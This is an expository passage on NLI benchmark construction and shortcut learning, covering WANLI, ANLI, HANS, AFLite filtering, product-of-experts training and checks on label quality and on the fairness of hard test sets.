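Liu and colleagues recruited reviewers on Mechanical Turk with a qualification test, which 69 of 300 applicants passed. Two reviewers saw each pair without a label. They could label it as it stood, revise it first, or discard it if it was offensive or needed too much work.

The guidelines cover several cases that SNLI's instructions left open. Reviewers could use a little background knowledge, so visiting Mt. Fuji entails visiting Japan. A conditional sentence is neutral towards both of its parts. Reviewers could assume that two phrases refer to the same thing if there was enough evidence, so a music building with 55 rooms contradicts "The building has only one room." A statement entails a question that it answers, so a statement that Jane is coming at 6 entails "When is Jane coming?"

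Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either reviewer discarded it, and kept a revision only if both reviewers had revised the pair. They were strict about revisions because, in pilots, reviewers who rewrote freely brought back the annotation artefacts of earlier datasets. They kept 90.87% of the reviewed pairs, and only 3.54% of these were revised. Most revisions were slight, such as replacing "It" with "The power plant" to make clear what the sentence was about.

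Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60 for the pairs that both reviewers labelled without revising. When the reviewers chose different labels, the dataset includes one of the two labels, picked at random.

Reviewing an example is much quicker than writing one. WANLI's reviewers earned $0.12 per pair and a median of $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per pair, or 38 seconds for both reviews. In ANLI, writing one verified example took three to six minutes on average, not counting the verifiers' time. At $0.12 each, the reviews for WANLI cost about $28,500, roughly 40 times as much as generating the examples.

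The reviewers' labels often differed from the ones the prompts had asked for, so using the prompts' labels would have introduced many errors. The selected pairs came from equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction prompts, but only 15% of WANLI's pairs are contradictions. If the reviewed pairs were balanced in the same way, at most about 40% of those meant as contradictions ended up in the dataset with that label. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 has trouble writing contradictions because it learned from mostly coherent text.

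### Accuracy on the WANLI test set

Liu and colleagues set aside 5,000 pairs at random as a test set, with 1,858 entailments, 2,397 neutral pairs and 745 contradictions. The table shows how RoBERTa-large scored on this set after training on different datasets. A baseline that always answers "neutral" scores 48%.

| Training data | Training pairs | Accuracy on WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 64.62% |
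| MultiNLI, SNLI and ANLI | 943,000 | 65.10% |
| MultiNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 62.84% |
| MultiNLI, most ambiguous pairs | 103,000 | 61.15% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 75.40% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 75.26% |

The model trained on MultiNLI scored 90.3% on MultiNLI's own matched development set, about 26 points higher than on WANLI. Adding training data from older datasets made almost no difference. Training on MultiNLI's most ambiguous pairs didn't help either, which suggests that the new pairs contribute something the seeds alone do not.

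Better inference may explain only part of the 10.8-point gain from training on WANLI. The test set has the same distribution as the training data, so the model could also have learned that contradictions are rare. It may also have trained on pairs closely related to those in the test set. WANLI's pairs come from 57,825 seeds, an average of nearly two per seed, and a purely random split would put some pairs from the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues also report gains on all eight test sets they tried from other sources, which are better evidence that the training helped.

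WANLI may also be harder for RoBERTa-large than for other models, because the filter chose pairs on which that model's predictions varied. T5-base, which wasn't used to build the dataset, showed a similar pattern, scoring 61.72% after training on MultiNLI and 72.56% after training on WANLI. But T5-base is smaller, so we can't use its lower scores to measure how much the selection lowered RoBERTa-large's.

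More recent models have also had difficulty with WANLI. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on SNLI and tested them on other datasets. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat DeBERTa-large, a model of the same type as RoBERTa, by 24 points on the third round of ANLI (61.5% against 37.1%), but by only one point on WANLI (62.6% against 61.6%). WANLI is evidently difficult in a different way from ANLI. The randomly chosen labels may be part of the reason, since no model can reliably predict a random choice.

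### In what sense WANLI tests for shortcuts

WANLI's builders made the dataset chiefly for training, and more than 95% of its pairs are in the training set. Unlike the builders of HANS, they didn't name a shortcut to test for, and they didn't ask anyone to fool a model. WANLI's value as a test for shortcuts rests on the indirect argument that a model's predictions fluctuate on pairs where a cue and the correct rule give different answers. The argument is plausible, but a wrong answer on WANLI doesn't show which cue, if any, caused the error.

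Similarity in meaning between premise and hypothesis is a weaker cue to the label in WANLI than in MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues measured this similarity using a separate language model. In MultiNLI, entailed pairs are the most similar, followed by neutral pairs and then contradictions, so similarity alone helps a good deal in predicting the label. In WANLI, the three groups overlap much more, and neutral pairs and contradictions are almost indistinguishable by this measure.

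Selecting examples on which a model's predictions waver also lowers scores less than selecting examples it gets wrong. The model used as the adversary in ANLI's first round scores zero on that round, whereas RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI still labels nearly two thirds of the WANLI test pairs correctly.

Liu and colleagues chose collaboration partly because adversarial collection takes more effort from writers and produces data that depends so heavily on the adversary that comparisons between models can be unfair. In ANLI, for example, RoBERTa did worse than BERT on the rounds that targeted RoBERTa.

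They also argue that training on adversarial data doesn't help models on ordinary tests. Their evidence comes from a question-answering experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups wrote about the same passages for the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

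The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions. The adversarial questions usually helped on older adversarial tests. RoBERTa, for instance, gained between 6 and 9 points from training on questions that had fooled BERT. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones. This is good evidence against training on adversarial data, at least for question answering, though it doesn't show that adversarial examples make a bad test.

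*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) warns that building a test only from examples a model gets wrong tends to make the test less diverse. It can exclude skills that the task requires because that model already handles them. A new model could then lack one of those skills without scoring any lower. WANLI has a milder form of this problem, since its filter discards pairs that RoBERTa labels consistently, including those it consistently gets right.

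Finally, Liu and colleagues object that an estimated 58% of ANLI examples require outside knowledge or additional facts, which they say is arguably separate from understanding entailment. Nie and colleagues put the share at about 55%. This is the weakest of the objections, because NLI has allowed ordinary background knowledge since the first PASCAL contest. WANLI's guidelines allow it too, as the Mt. Fuji example shows, so the two datasets differ mainly in how much knowledge they require.

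### Cues that remain in WANLI

To look for annotation artefacts, Liu and colleagues balanced the labels and trained a fastText classifier on WANLI's hypotheses alone. It scored 41.6% on the test set, compared with 49.6% for MultiNLI with a training set of the same size. Chance is 33%, so by this measure WANLI's hypotheses still contain cues to the label, about half as strong as those in MultiNLI.

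The premises also contain cues to the label, and a classifier given only the premises scored 42.9%. In MultiNLI, the premise alone can't predict the label because every premise appears once with each label. GPT-3 wrote each WANLI premise and hypothesis together, so patterns associated with one label can appear in both. Audits of model-written data should therefore include a premise-only baseline as well as the usual hypothesis-only one.

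Some single words still predict a label. "Not" and "no" do so in both datasets, but most of the others are new. Some, such as "second" and "was", are puzzling. Liu and colleagues think these words may come from the prompts, which used a different connecting word and different examples for each label. A list of known artefacts from human-written datasets would not have included them.

WANLI is also biased towards the United States, which accounts for 46% of the places it mentions, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. This bias doesn't necessarily reveal the labels, but it makes WANLI a weaker test of how models handle text from elsewhere.

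### Model-written data without selection or review

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found more cues in text from language models than in text from crowdworkers when the models took the workers' place, although WANLI might suggest the opposite. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training premises. Each model wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for every premise. Proebsting and Poliak then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results.

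A BERT classifier scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. Classifiers that had seen only SNLI's hypotheses also did better on GPT-4's examples than on SNLI's own:

| Classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on GPT-4's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 64% | 82% |
| BERT | 72% | 88% |

GPT-4 therefore reproduced many of the workers' habits, and did so more regularly. Wrong labels don't explain this, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels and 92.7% of the SNLI labels they checked.

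The most common give-away words show how repetitive the models were. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times in about 134,000 training hypotheses, and 92% of these uses were in contradictions. Given two women hiking in the wilderness, for example, it wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool." If the word occurs once per hypothesis, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. Each of SNLI's strongest contradiction words occurs in at most about 3% of its contradictions. Mistral was similarly repetitive about people sitting on benches.

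The procedure is probably part of the cause. SNLI had about 2,500 writers, whose habits partly offset each other, while each of these datasets came from a single model. The models also answered each request separately, so they couldn't follow the advice to workers not to reuse a sentence. Some words seem to have come from the prompt. "Someone" and "catch", which strongly indicate a neutral hypothesis in Llama's data, both occur in the prompt's neutral example. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, and a different one might have produced different patterns.

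WANLI's procedure differs in several ways that could explain its weaker cues. Each prompt contained a different group of examples, the seeds had few cues to copy, the filter removed pairs that were easy for RoBERTa, and people supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues couldn't say which mattered most, because testing each would have meant paying for another large dataset.

Later work suggests that the instructions given to the language model matter too. Stacey and colleagues found that model-written NLI examples were often too simple. When they asked for four-sentence premises and for hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise, training on these examples improved accuracy on both easier and harder tests.

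In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote some pairs in the style of MultiNLI and others under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those for which every label matched the intended one. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, well above its 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. It scored only 41.9% on the 148 pairs written to avoid cues, with a standard error of about 4 points because there were so few pairs. The classifier could use only cues it had learned from MultiNLI, so it could have missed new ones like WANLI's "second" and "was".

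## Checking whether retraining removes a shortcut

When a test exposes a shortcut, researchers often retrain the model on examples where the shortcut fails. A higher score on the same test doesn't prove that retraining removed the shortcut, because the model may have learned to recognise the test's sentence types while still using the shortcut elsewhere. To find out, researchers need to test the model on examples unlike the new training data.

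### Adding HANS-like sentences to MultiNLI

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs to MultiNLI, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. The added pairs came from the same 30 templates as HANS, but none of them were in HANS. The table shows how all four models' results changed on the non-entailed pairs and on MultiNLI's own test set.

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MultiNLI |
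|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% | 72.4% → 66.0% |
| ESIM | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 77.3% → 77.6% |
| SPINN | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% | 67.0% → 63.9% |
| BERT | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

All four models still got at least 92% of the entailed pairs right in every category, so they hadn't simply started to reject everything.

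After retraining, ESIM and BERT reached 100% with their architectures unchanged, so their earlier failures came mainly from the MultiNLI training data. DA scored 26% on overlap because its architecture ignores word order.

Architecture also made some difference to the original scores. SPINN did slightly better than DA and ESIM on subsequences and constituents. McCoy and colleagues infer from this that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that SPINN's parse trees helped it use that evidence.

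### Withholding some of the templates

A model could score 100% by memorising the 30 templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out a different six of the 30 sentence types, and tested the models on the types they had left out. The table gives some of BERT's results.

| Withheld type | Example of the premise | Correct label | MultiNLI alone | With 24 other types added |
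|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| Adverb | Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. | Entailed | 100% | 96% |
| Clause after "unless", "if" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | Not entailed | 49% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
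| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

BERT's clearest success was on the adverbs. It did well on both labels, although the added data contained neither adverb type. McCoy and colleagues think the other sentence types trained it not to treat every clause in a premise as entailed, so it relied on what it had already learned about words like "probably" and "certainly". None of the other three models did well on both types, which suggests that BERT learned about these adverbs in pretraining.

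BERT got 100% of the "unless" sentences right but only 3% of the "because" sentences in the same experiment, so the perfect score came from rejecting nearly every clause of this kind, regardless of the word that introduced it.

BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut for passives, giving every passive the label that passives had in the added data. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT went from accepting every entailed passive to rejecting every one. When they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, BERT accepted all of those.

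When a type was withheld from training, BERT's accuracy on it averaged 56% across the 15 non-entailed types, compared with 12% after training on MultiNLI alone. Across the 15 entailed types, the average fell from 98% to 73%. Some of what BERT learned carried over to new constructions, but part of the gain came from predicting non-entailment more often. These averages are approximate because BERT's scores on some HANS types vary by tens of percentage points between random seeds.

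McCoy and colleagues also tried another research group's test, which consists of comparisons. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. HANS contains no comparisons, and this test also uses different words and many implausible sentences. On short non-entailed pairs, the added HANS-like data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

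BERT still got all the entailed comparisons right, so the gain here didn't come from predicting non-entailment more often. This is the best evidence that retraining helped beyond the templates, though it hardly helped with long sentences.

### Training on adversarial examples

ANLI's training data covers whatever faults its writers found, so it might repair a wider range than HANS-like data, which covers three known heuristics. To test its value, Nie and colleagues replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training pairs with ANLI pairs, keeping the total the same. They did this once with a reduced training set and once with a set as large as SNLI and MultiNLI combined. The ANLI columns give accuracy on the development sets.

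| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced set, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| Same size, partly ANLI | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| Full set, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Same size, partly ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

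The gains of 15 to 28 points in the reduced set can't be due to extra data, and scores on SNLI and MultiNLI barely drop. But ANLI's development sets come from the same collection process as its training set, so this experiment resembles testing on HANS after training on HANS templates. In rounds 2 and 3, the repaired models also score about the same as a model trained on ANLI hypotheses without their premises.

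The stress tests by Naik and colleagues are a better check because they have a different origin. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER with the same model after adding ANLI. (This comparison doesn't control for size, since ANLI adds about 163,000 pairs.)

| Stress test (matched half, where there are two) | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
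| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation phrase added | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap reduced | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Nie and colleagues write that ANLI appears particularly useful for all four tests, but their figures support this only for the first two. The large gain on the numerical test makes sense because ANLI is rich in numerical examples. ANLI made almost no difference on the other two tests, the ones designed to distract a model with surface cues. RoBERTa seems to have gained some missing skills from ANLI without becoming any less sensitive to those cues.

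ANLI also differs from SNLI and MultiNLI in the length and source of its premises, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of trying to fool a model. Kaushik and colleagues isolated that effect in a question-answering experiment by assigning writers at random. Their results, averaged over ten runs, show that the benefit can be narrow. On nine of the 12 non-targeted datasets, BERT did significantly worse after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions, and the gap was more than 10 points on six of them. On SQuAD, for instance, it gave exactly the right answer to 42.6% of questions instead of 56.4%.

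One exception was DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on the adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on the ordinary ones. DROP's writers had also been asked for questions that models got wrong. Trying to fool BERT changed the mix of questions as well as their difficulty. Those writers asked more numerical questions than the others did, which may also have helped on DROP.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions, including those that BERT had answered correctly. These models usually did better than models trained only on the questions it had answered wrongly, both on older adversarial tests and on the other datasets. Nie and colleagues had found that verified model errors were much more useful for training than the unverified examples, but their tests consist entirely of verified model errors, which favours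 training data of the same kind.

Mixing the adversarial questions with the original training data reduced the drop in performance on ordinary tests. This may explain why accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI held up in the ANLI experiment, where the adversarial pairs replaced only part of the training data.

### How gains carry over between tests

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different combinations of datasets and ran every model on the same tests. The table shows some of their results. The ANLI column combines all three rounds, and Diagnostics is the hand-made test that Swayamdipta and colleagues also used.

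| Training data | Training pairs | HANS | ANLI | WANLI | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.08% | 32.37% | 64.62% | 68.47% |
| MultiNLI and ANLI | 556,000 | 77.94% | 53.84% | 65.93% | 66.84% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.00% | 36.78% | 75.26% | 71.64% |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 80.58% | 55.21% | 63.85% | 65.67% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.28% | 41.12% | 75.40% | 72.73% |
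| ANLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 88.58% | 56.59% | 75.84% | 72.82% |

Improvement on one of these tests does not reliably predict improvement on the others. Adding ANLI to MultiNLI raises the ANLI score by more than 21 points but leaves the HANS score unchanged. Training on WANLI alone gives the best HANS score, even though WANLI was not designed around the HANS heuristics, but it raises the ANLI score only to 41.12%. A researcher using only one test would therefore choose ANLI's training data if that test were ANLI, but WANLI's if it were HANS.

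Keeping the old data can make retraining less effective. Training on WANLI and MultiNLI together gives a HANS score 7 points lower than training on WANLI alone, possibly because MultiNLI brings back many pairs on which the heuristics work. Liu and colleagues were surprised by this result.

Some gains may have little to do with shortcuts. In QNLI, another test that Liu and colleagues used, the hypothesis is a question, and the premise counts as entailing the question if the premise contains the answer. RoBERTa scored 52.69% on QNLI after training on MultiNLI and 81.40% after training on WANLI. WANLI's reviewers had instructions to label such pairs the same way, so the model may simply have learned this convention.

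### Training alongside a shortcut-only model

Another kind of repair keeps the training data and changes the loss. In product-of-experts training, researchers pair the main model with a second model that can use only the shortcut:

1. They train the shortcut-only model on the usual labels and then stop changing it.
2. For each training pair, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
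3. They calculate the loss from these combined probabilities but adjust only the main model.
4. At test time, they drop the shortcut-only model and use the main model alone.

For a label *y*, the combined probability and the loss are

p(y) = p_main(y) · p_shortcut(y) / Σₖ p_main(k) · p_shortcut(k), with loss = −log p(correct label).

To see why this discourages the shortcut, suppose 20 training pairs have complete word overlap, and 18 are entailed, one is neutral and one is a contradiction. The shortcut-only model gives every pair a 90% probability of entailment and 5% for each other label. The main model hasn't learned anything yet, so it gives each label a probability of one third.

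In ordinary training, each entailed pair pushes the main model's entailment score up by 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and each of the other two pairs pushes it down by about 0.33. The total push is strongly upward, so the model learns to associate overlap with entailment. In product-of-experts training, the combined probability of entailment is already 90%, so each entailed pair pushes the score up by only 0.10 and each of the other two pushes it down by 0.90. Both totals are 1.80, so they cancel out. The pushes on the neutral and contradiction scores also cancel out, so the main model gains nothing by learning the shortcut. It can reduce the loss only by finding something other than overlap that distinguishes these pairs.

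*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) tested this method on HANS. Its shortcut-only model was a linear classifier whose inputs measured how closely the words of the two sentences matched. The method raised a recurrent network's HANS score by about three points, to 53.7%. BERT trained this way scored 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MultiNLI. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested had averaged 55% on HANS, but a fair comparison would need a BERT model trained in the same set-up without the method. Scores also varied widely between runs, and *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* speculates that combining two models may add to the instability.

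The linear classifier works only if researchers already know the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces it with a weak model that learns shortcuts from the data. On HANS, the weak model relied heavily on overlap, and training against it significantly improved accuracy on the non-entailed pairs but slightly reduced it on MultiNLI.

### UNMASK's results by subset

Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, automates the search for shortcuts. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns in MultiNLI and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for a sentence pair. The pipeline keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

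GPT-4o then rewrites pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model was using the pattern if removing it reliably lowers the probability the model gives to the label associated with it. BERT used nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa used six, and both models used word overlap and negation.

They used these patterns in several repair methods, including product of experts. Another method, LEACE, erases the directions in a model's internal vectors that carry the patterns. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed parts of HANS and on all of HANS, as means and standard deviations over three seeds.

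| Model | Training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 1.4 ± 1.2% | 5.3 ± 0.9% | 52.4 ± 1.7% |
| BERT | Product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9% | 15.3 ± 2.7% | 29.0 ± 1.9% | 63.8 ± 4.1% |
| BERT | LEACE | 50.2 ± 12.5% | 35.8 ± 25.5% | 34.3 ± 12.7% | 57.3 ± 4.2% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5% | 30.2 ± 6.7% | 40.7 ± 4.4% | 74.5 ± 1.4% |
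| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9% | 36.4 ± 5.1% | 52.0 ± 4.4% | 78.0 ± 1.1% |
| RoBERTa | LEACE | 94.9 ± 2.9% | 59.3 ± 10.2% | 63.1 ± 5.6% | 71.6 ± 5.4% |

Product-of-experts training clearly helped BERT on the overlap pairs, but it's hard to say by how much, because the three runs scored 37.4%, 50.9% and 74.7%. Even the lowest score is far above the average for ordinary training. On the subsequence pairs, BERT still got about 85% wrong, much worse than guessing, so the training weakened the shortcut without removing it. For RoBERTa, the gain on the subsequence pairs is about as large as the spread between seeds.

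The results for LEACE show why accuracy on entailed pairs matters too. With LEACE, RoBERTa gets its highest scores in all three non-entailed categories, but its overall score is lower than with ordinary training. Ravuru and Srivastava report that accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa. Their other figures imply 75% and 71%, which are still large falls. LEACE thus made the models reject more hypotheses, whether or not the premise entailed them.

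The paper also reports that every other method kept accuracy on entailed examples above 97%. But the scores in the table imply about 95% for BERT with product of experts, so that method also lost a little accuracy on these examples.

The spread between seeds also weakens one of their comparisons. When they replaced UNMASK's patterns with a simpler list of single words that predict labels, BERT scored 40.1% on the overlap pairs, 14 points below the UNMASK average. But they trained the simpler version with only one seed, and one of the three UNMASK runs also scored below 40.1%.

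Directly measuring how much a model relies on a pattern also isn't enough to show whether retraining has removed a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much removing the patterns changed BERT's predictions before and after each repair. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups of examples reduced the effect by 62% on average, compared with 52% for product of experts, but it did not improve performance on HANS. Success on HANS did not carry over to ANLI either, where BERT and RoBERTa with product of experts both scored below 33% in every round.

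### Training on a model's own examples

Retraining might also strengthen a shortcut if a language model writes the new training examples and they reflect its own habits. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They fine-tuned one copy on MultiNLI to write new NLI pairs and another to label pairs, then trained the second copy further on up to 73,080 of the first one's pairs. They expected the second copy's MultiNLI accuracy to rise and its HANS accuracy to fall.

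Zhang and Pavlick tried six versions of the labelling model, which had first trained on anywhere from none to all of the available MultiNLI examples. The expected pattern appeared clearly in only one, which had started with 20,000 examples. The version that had started with all of MultiNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but its score didn't fall steadily as the synthetic data increased, and they considered that result inconclusive. In most cases, adding more of the original MultiNLI data still improved HANS accuracy more, or hurt it less, than adding the same amount of synthetic data.

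Their counts of overlapping pairs help explain why the damage was limited. The synthetic data contains more examples of the shortcut than MultiNLI does, but the shortcut is hardly more reliable there. Complete overlap is more than twice as common in the synthetic entailed pairs as in MultiNLI's (3.9% against 1.6%), but it's also about twice as common in the neutral and contradictory ones. If the labels are equally common, the overlap heuristic is right on about 91% of the synthetic pairs it applies to, compared with about 90% in MultiNLI.

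To check that the experiment could detect harm, Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased set in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs towards zero. Badly selected synthetic data can therefore strengthen a shortcut, but a single round of unselected data did not do so consistently. The study doesn't cover repeated rounds, in which small biases could build up.

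### How to judge a claimed repair

Four checks help to show whether a repair has removed a shortcut. They start with the cheapest:

1. **Separate the results by label.** Compare accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs within each type of sentence, before and after the repair. If one rises and the other falls by a similar amount, the model has probably only changed how readily it answers "entailment".
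2. **Run other test sets.** Include one that targets the same shortcut with different sentences, one built by a different method, and the original in-distribution test set, which shows what the repair cost.
3. **Repeat the training with several seeds.** Train the original and repaired models the same number of times and report every score.
4. **Withhold some phenomena from the repair data.** Leave out a whole construction and test on both its entailed and non-entailed forms. Then put one form back and test on the other, which shows whether the model now gives every sentence of that type the same label.

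## Checking that a hard test set is fair and correctly labelled

A model can fail a hard test without relying on a shortcut. The test's builders may have chosen examples because that particular model got them wrong, some labels may be wrong, or the answers may depend on facts that the premise doesn't give. Anyone who builds or uses such a test should check for these problems before interpreting the scores.

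### How AFLite removes easy examples

Researchers can make a test harder without writing anything new, by deleting the examples that models find easy. One method is AFLite (short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering), which comes from *WinoGrande* (2019). Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune an adversary model, such as RoBERTa, on a random tenth of the training data, then set that tenth aside.
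2. Use the adversary to turn every remaining example into a vector.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the vectors of 50,000 random examples and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random samples.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the proportion of its predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none that score below 0.75.
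6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

If the classifiers predicted an example's label 58 times and were right 52 times, the example would score 52/58, or 0.90, and the filter could delete it.

A linear classifier is too simple to work out an inference. If it can label an example after training on others, Le Bras and colleagues assume that the example repeats a pattern common in the dataset. Unlike HANS, their method doesn't require guessing the pattern. But the vectors come from a model that has already learned something about inference, so an example can also be predictable because the model makes the inference correctly. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are simply easy.

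With RoBERTa as the adversary, the filter kept 92,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training examples. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random examples. The accuracy of a version given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter removed many of the cues in the hypotheses.

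BERT scored 57.0% on the data filtered with RoBERTa, even lower than RoBERTa did, so the filtered set was also hard for a model other than the adversary. The choice of adversary still affected the gap between the two models. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on data filtered with BERT, but only 5.6 points on data filtered with RoBERTa.

### Whether the test is hard for every model

Suppose two models each label 80% of 1,000 pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. If a test builder keeps only the 200 pairs that the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally good. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the first model's disadvantage is usually smaller, but anyone using the test needs to know how large it is.

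Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined the fairness of adversarially filtered test sets using 18 pretrained models, from a very small relative of BERT to several versions of DeBERTa. They adapted AFLite to train its linear classifiers only on training examples, and used those classifiers to select which test examples to delete. They used each model in turn as the adversary and tested all 18 models, fine-tuned on the full training data, on every filtered test set.

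Stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI development set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa.

However, the order of the models changed considerably from one adversary to another. The filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the order may be noisy because every model scored close to chance. On the hardest versions of MultiNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to separate many neighbouring models. Phang and colleagues also filtered two question-answering datasets. Scores on these stayed well above chance, and the stronger models still tended to rank higher, so noise probably accounts for part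 of the instability.

When a model was tested on a set filtered using that same model, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Random changes can't explain this pattern, because they would have moved some models up, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern on ANLI's development sets, using models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. On round 1, about half the models did no better than chance, while the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, the adversary in both rounds, scored markedly below chance. So ANLI is hard for models in general, but unfairly hard for RoBERTa. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on filtering, because only two of the 18 models had served as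 adversaries for ANLI.

A score far below chance on a test with balanced labels is a warning sign, because random guessing would do better. The score of the adversary, the model used to filter the examples, shouldn't be used to show how difficult a test is. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models instead. They suggest that filtering with several different adversaries might spread the handicap more evenly, though it would take more computing.

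### How selecting errors collects bad labels

When an example is mislabelled, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. A test set built from examples that a model was marked wrong on will therefore also tend to include mislabelled ones.

Suppose that crowdworkers write 1,000 pairs and mislabel 3% of them. A model gets 10% of the 970 sound pairs wrong, which is 97 pairs, and disagrees with all 30 of the wrong labels. It then has 127 apparent errors, and 30 of them, or about 24%, are bad labels. In general, if a fraction *m* of the pairs is mislabelled and the model gets a fraction *e* of the rest wrong, the proportion of bad labels among its apparent errors is

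m / (m + (1 − m)e).

The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same 3% of wrong labels, the proportion rises to 38% for a model that gets 5% of the sound pairs wrong, and to 61% for one that gets 2% wrong. Verification can remove most of the wrong labels. If checkers catch 27 of the 30 and approve all 97 real errors, only 3% of the remaining labels will be wrong.

ANLI shows why this step matters, since its verifiers confirmed only about half of the model errors that adversaries seemed to have found. The linguist who later tagged the development sets for Williams and colleagues disagreed with 2.2% to 3.3% of the labels in each round. In one disputed pair, the premise explains how to limbo with a broom or a long pole, and the hypothesis "limbo is a type of dance" is labelled neutral. The linguist considered about another 3% of pairs ambiguous, such as one about whether a 2012 television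 film "is 7 years old this year". These figures rest mainly on one person's judgement, but they suggest that verification left few clear errors in ANLI.

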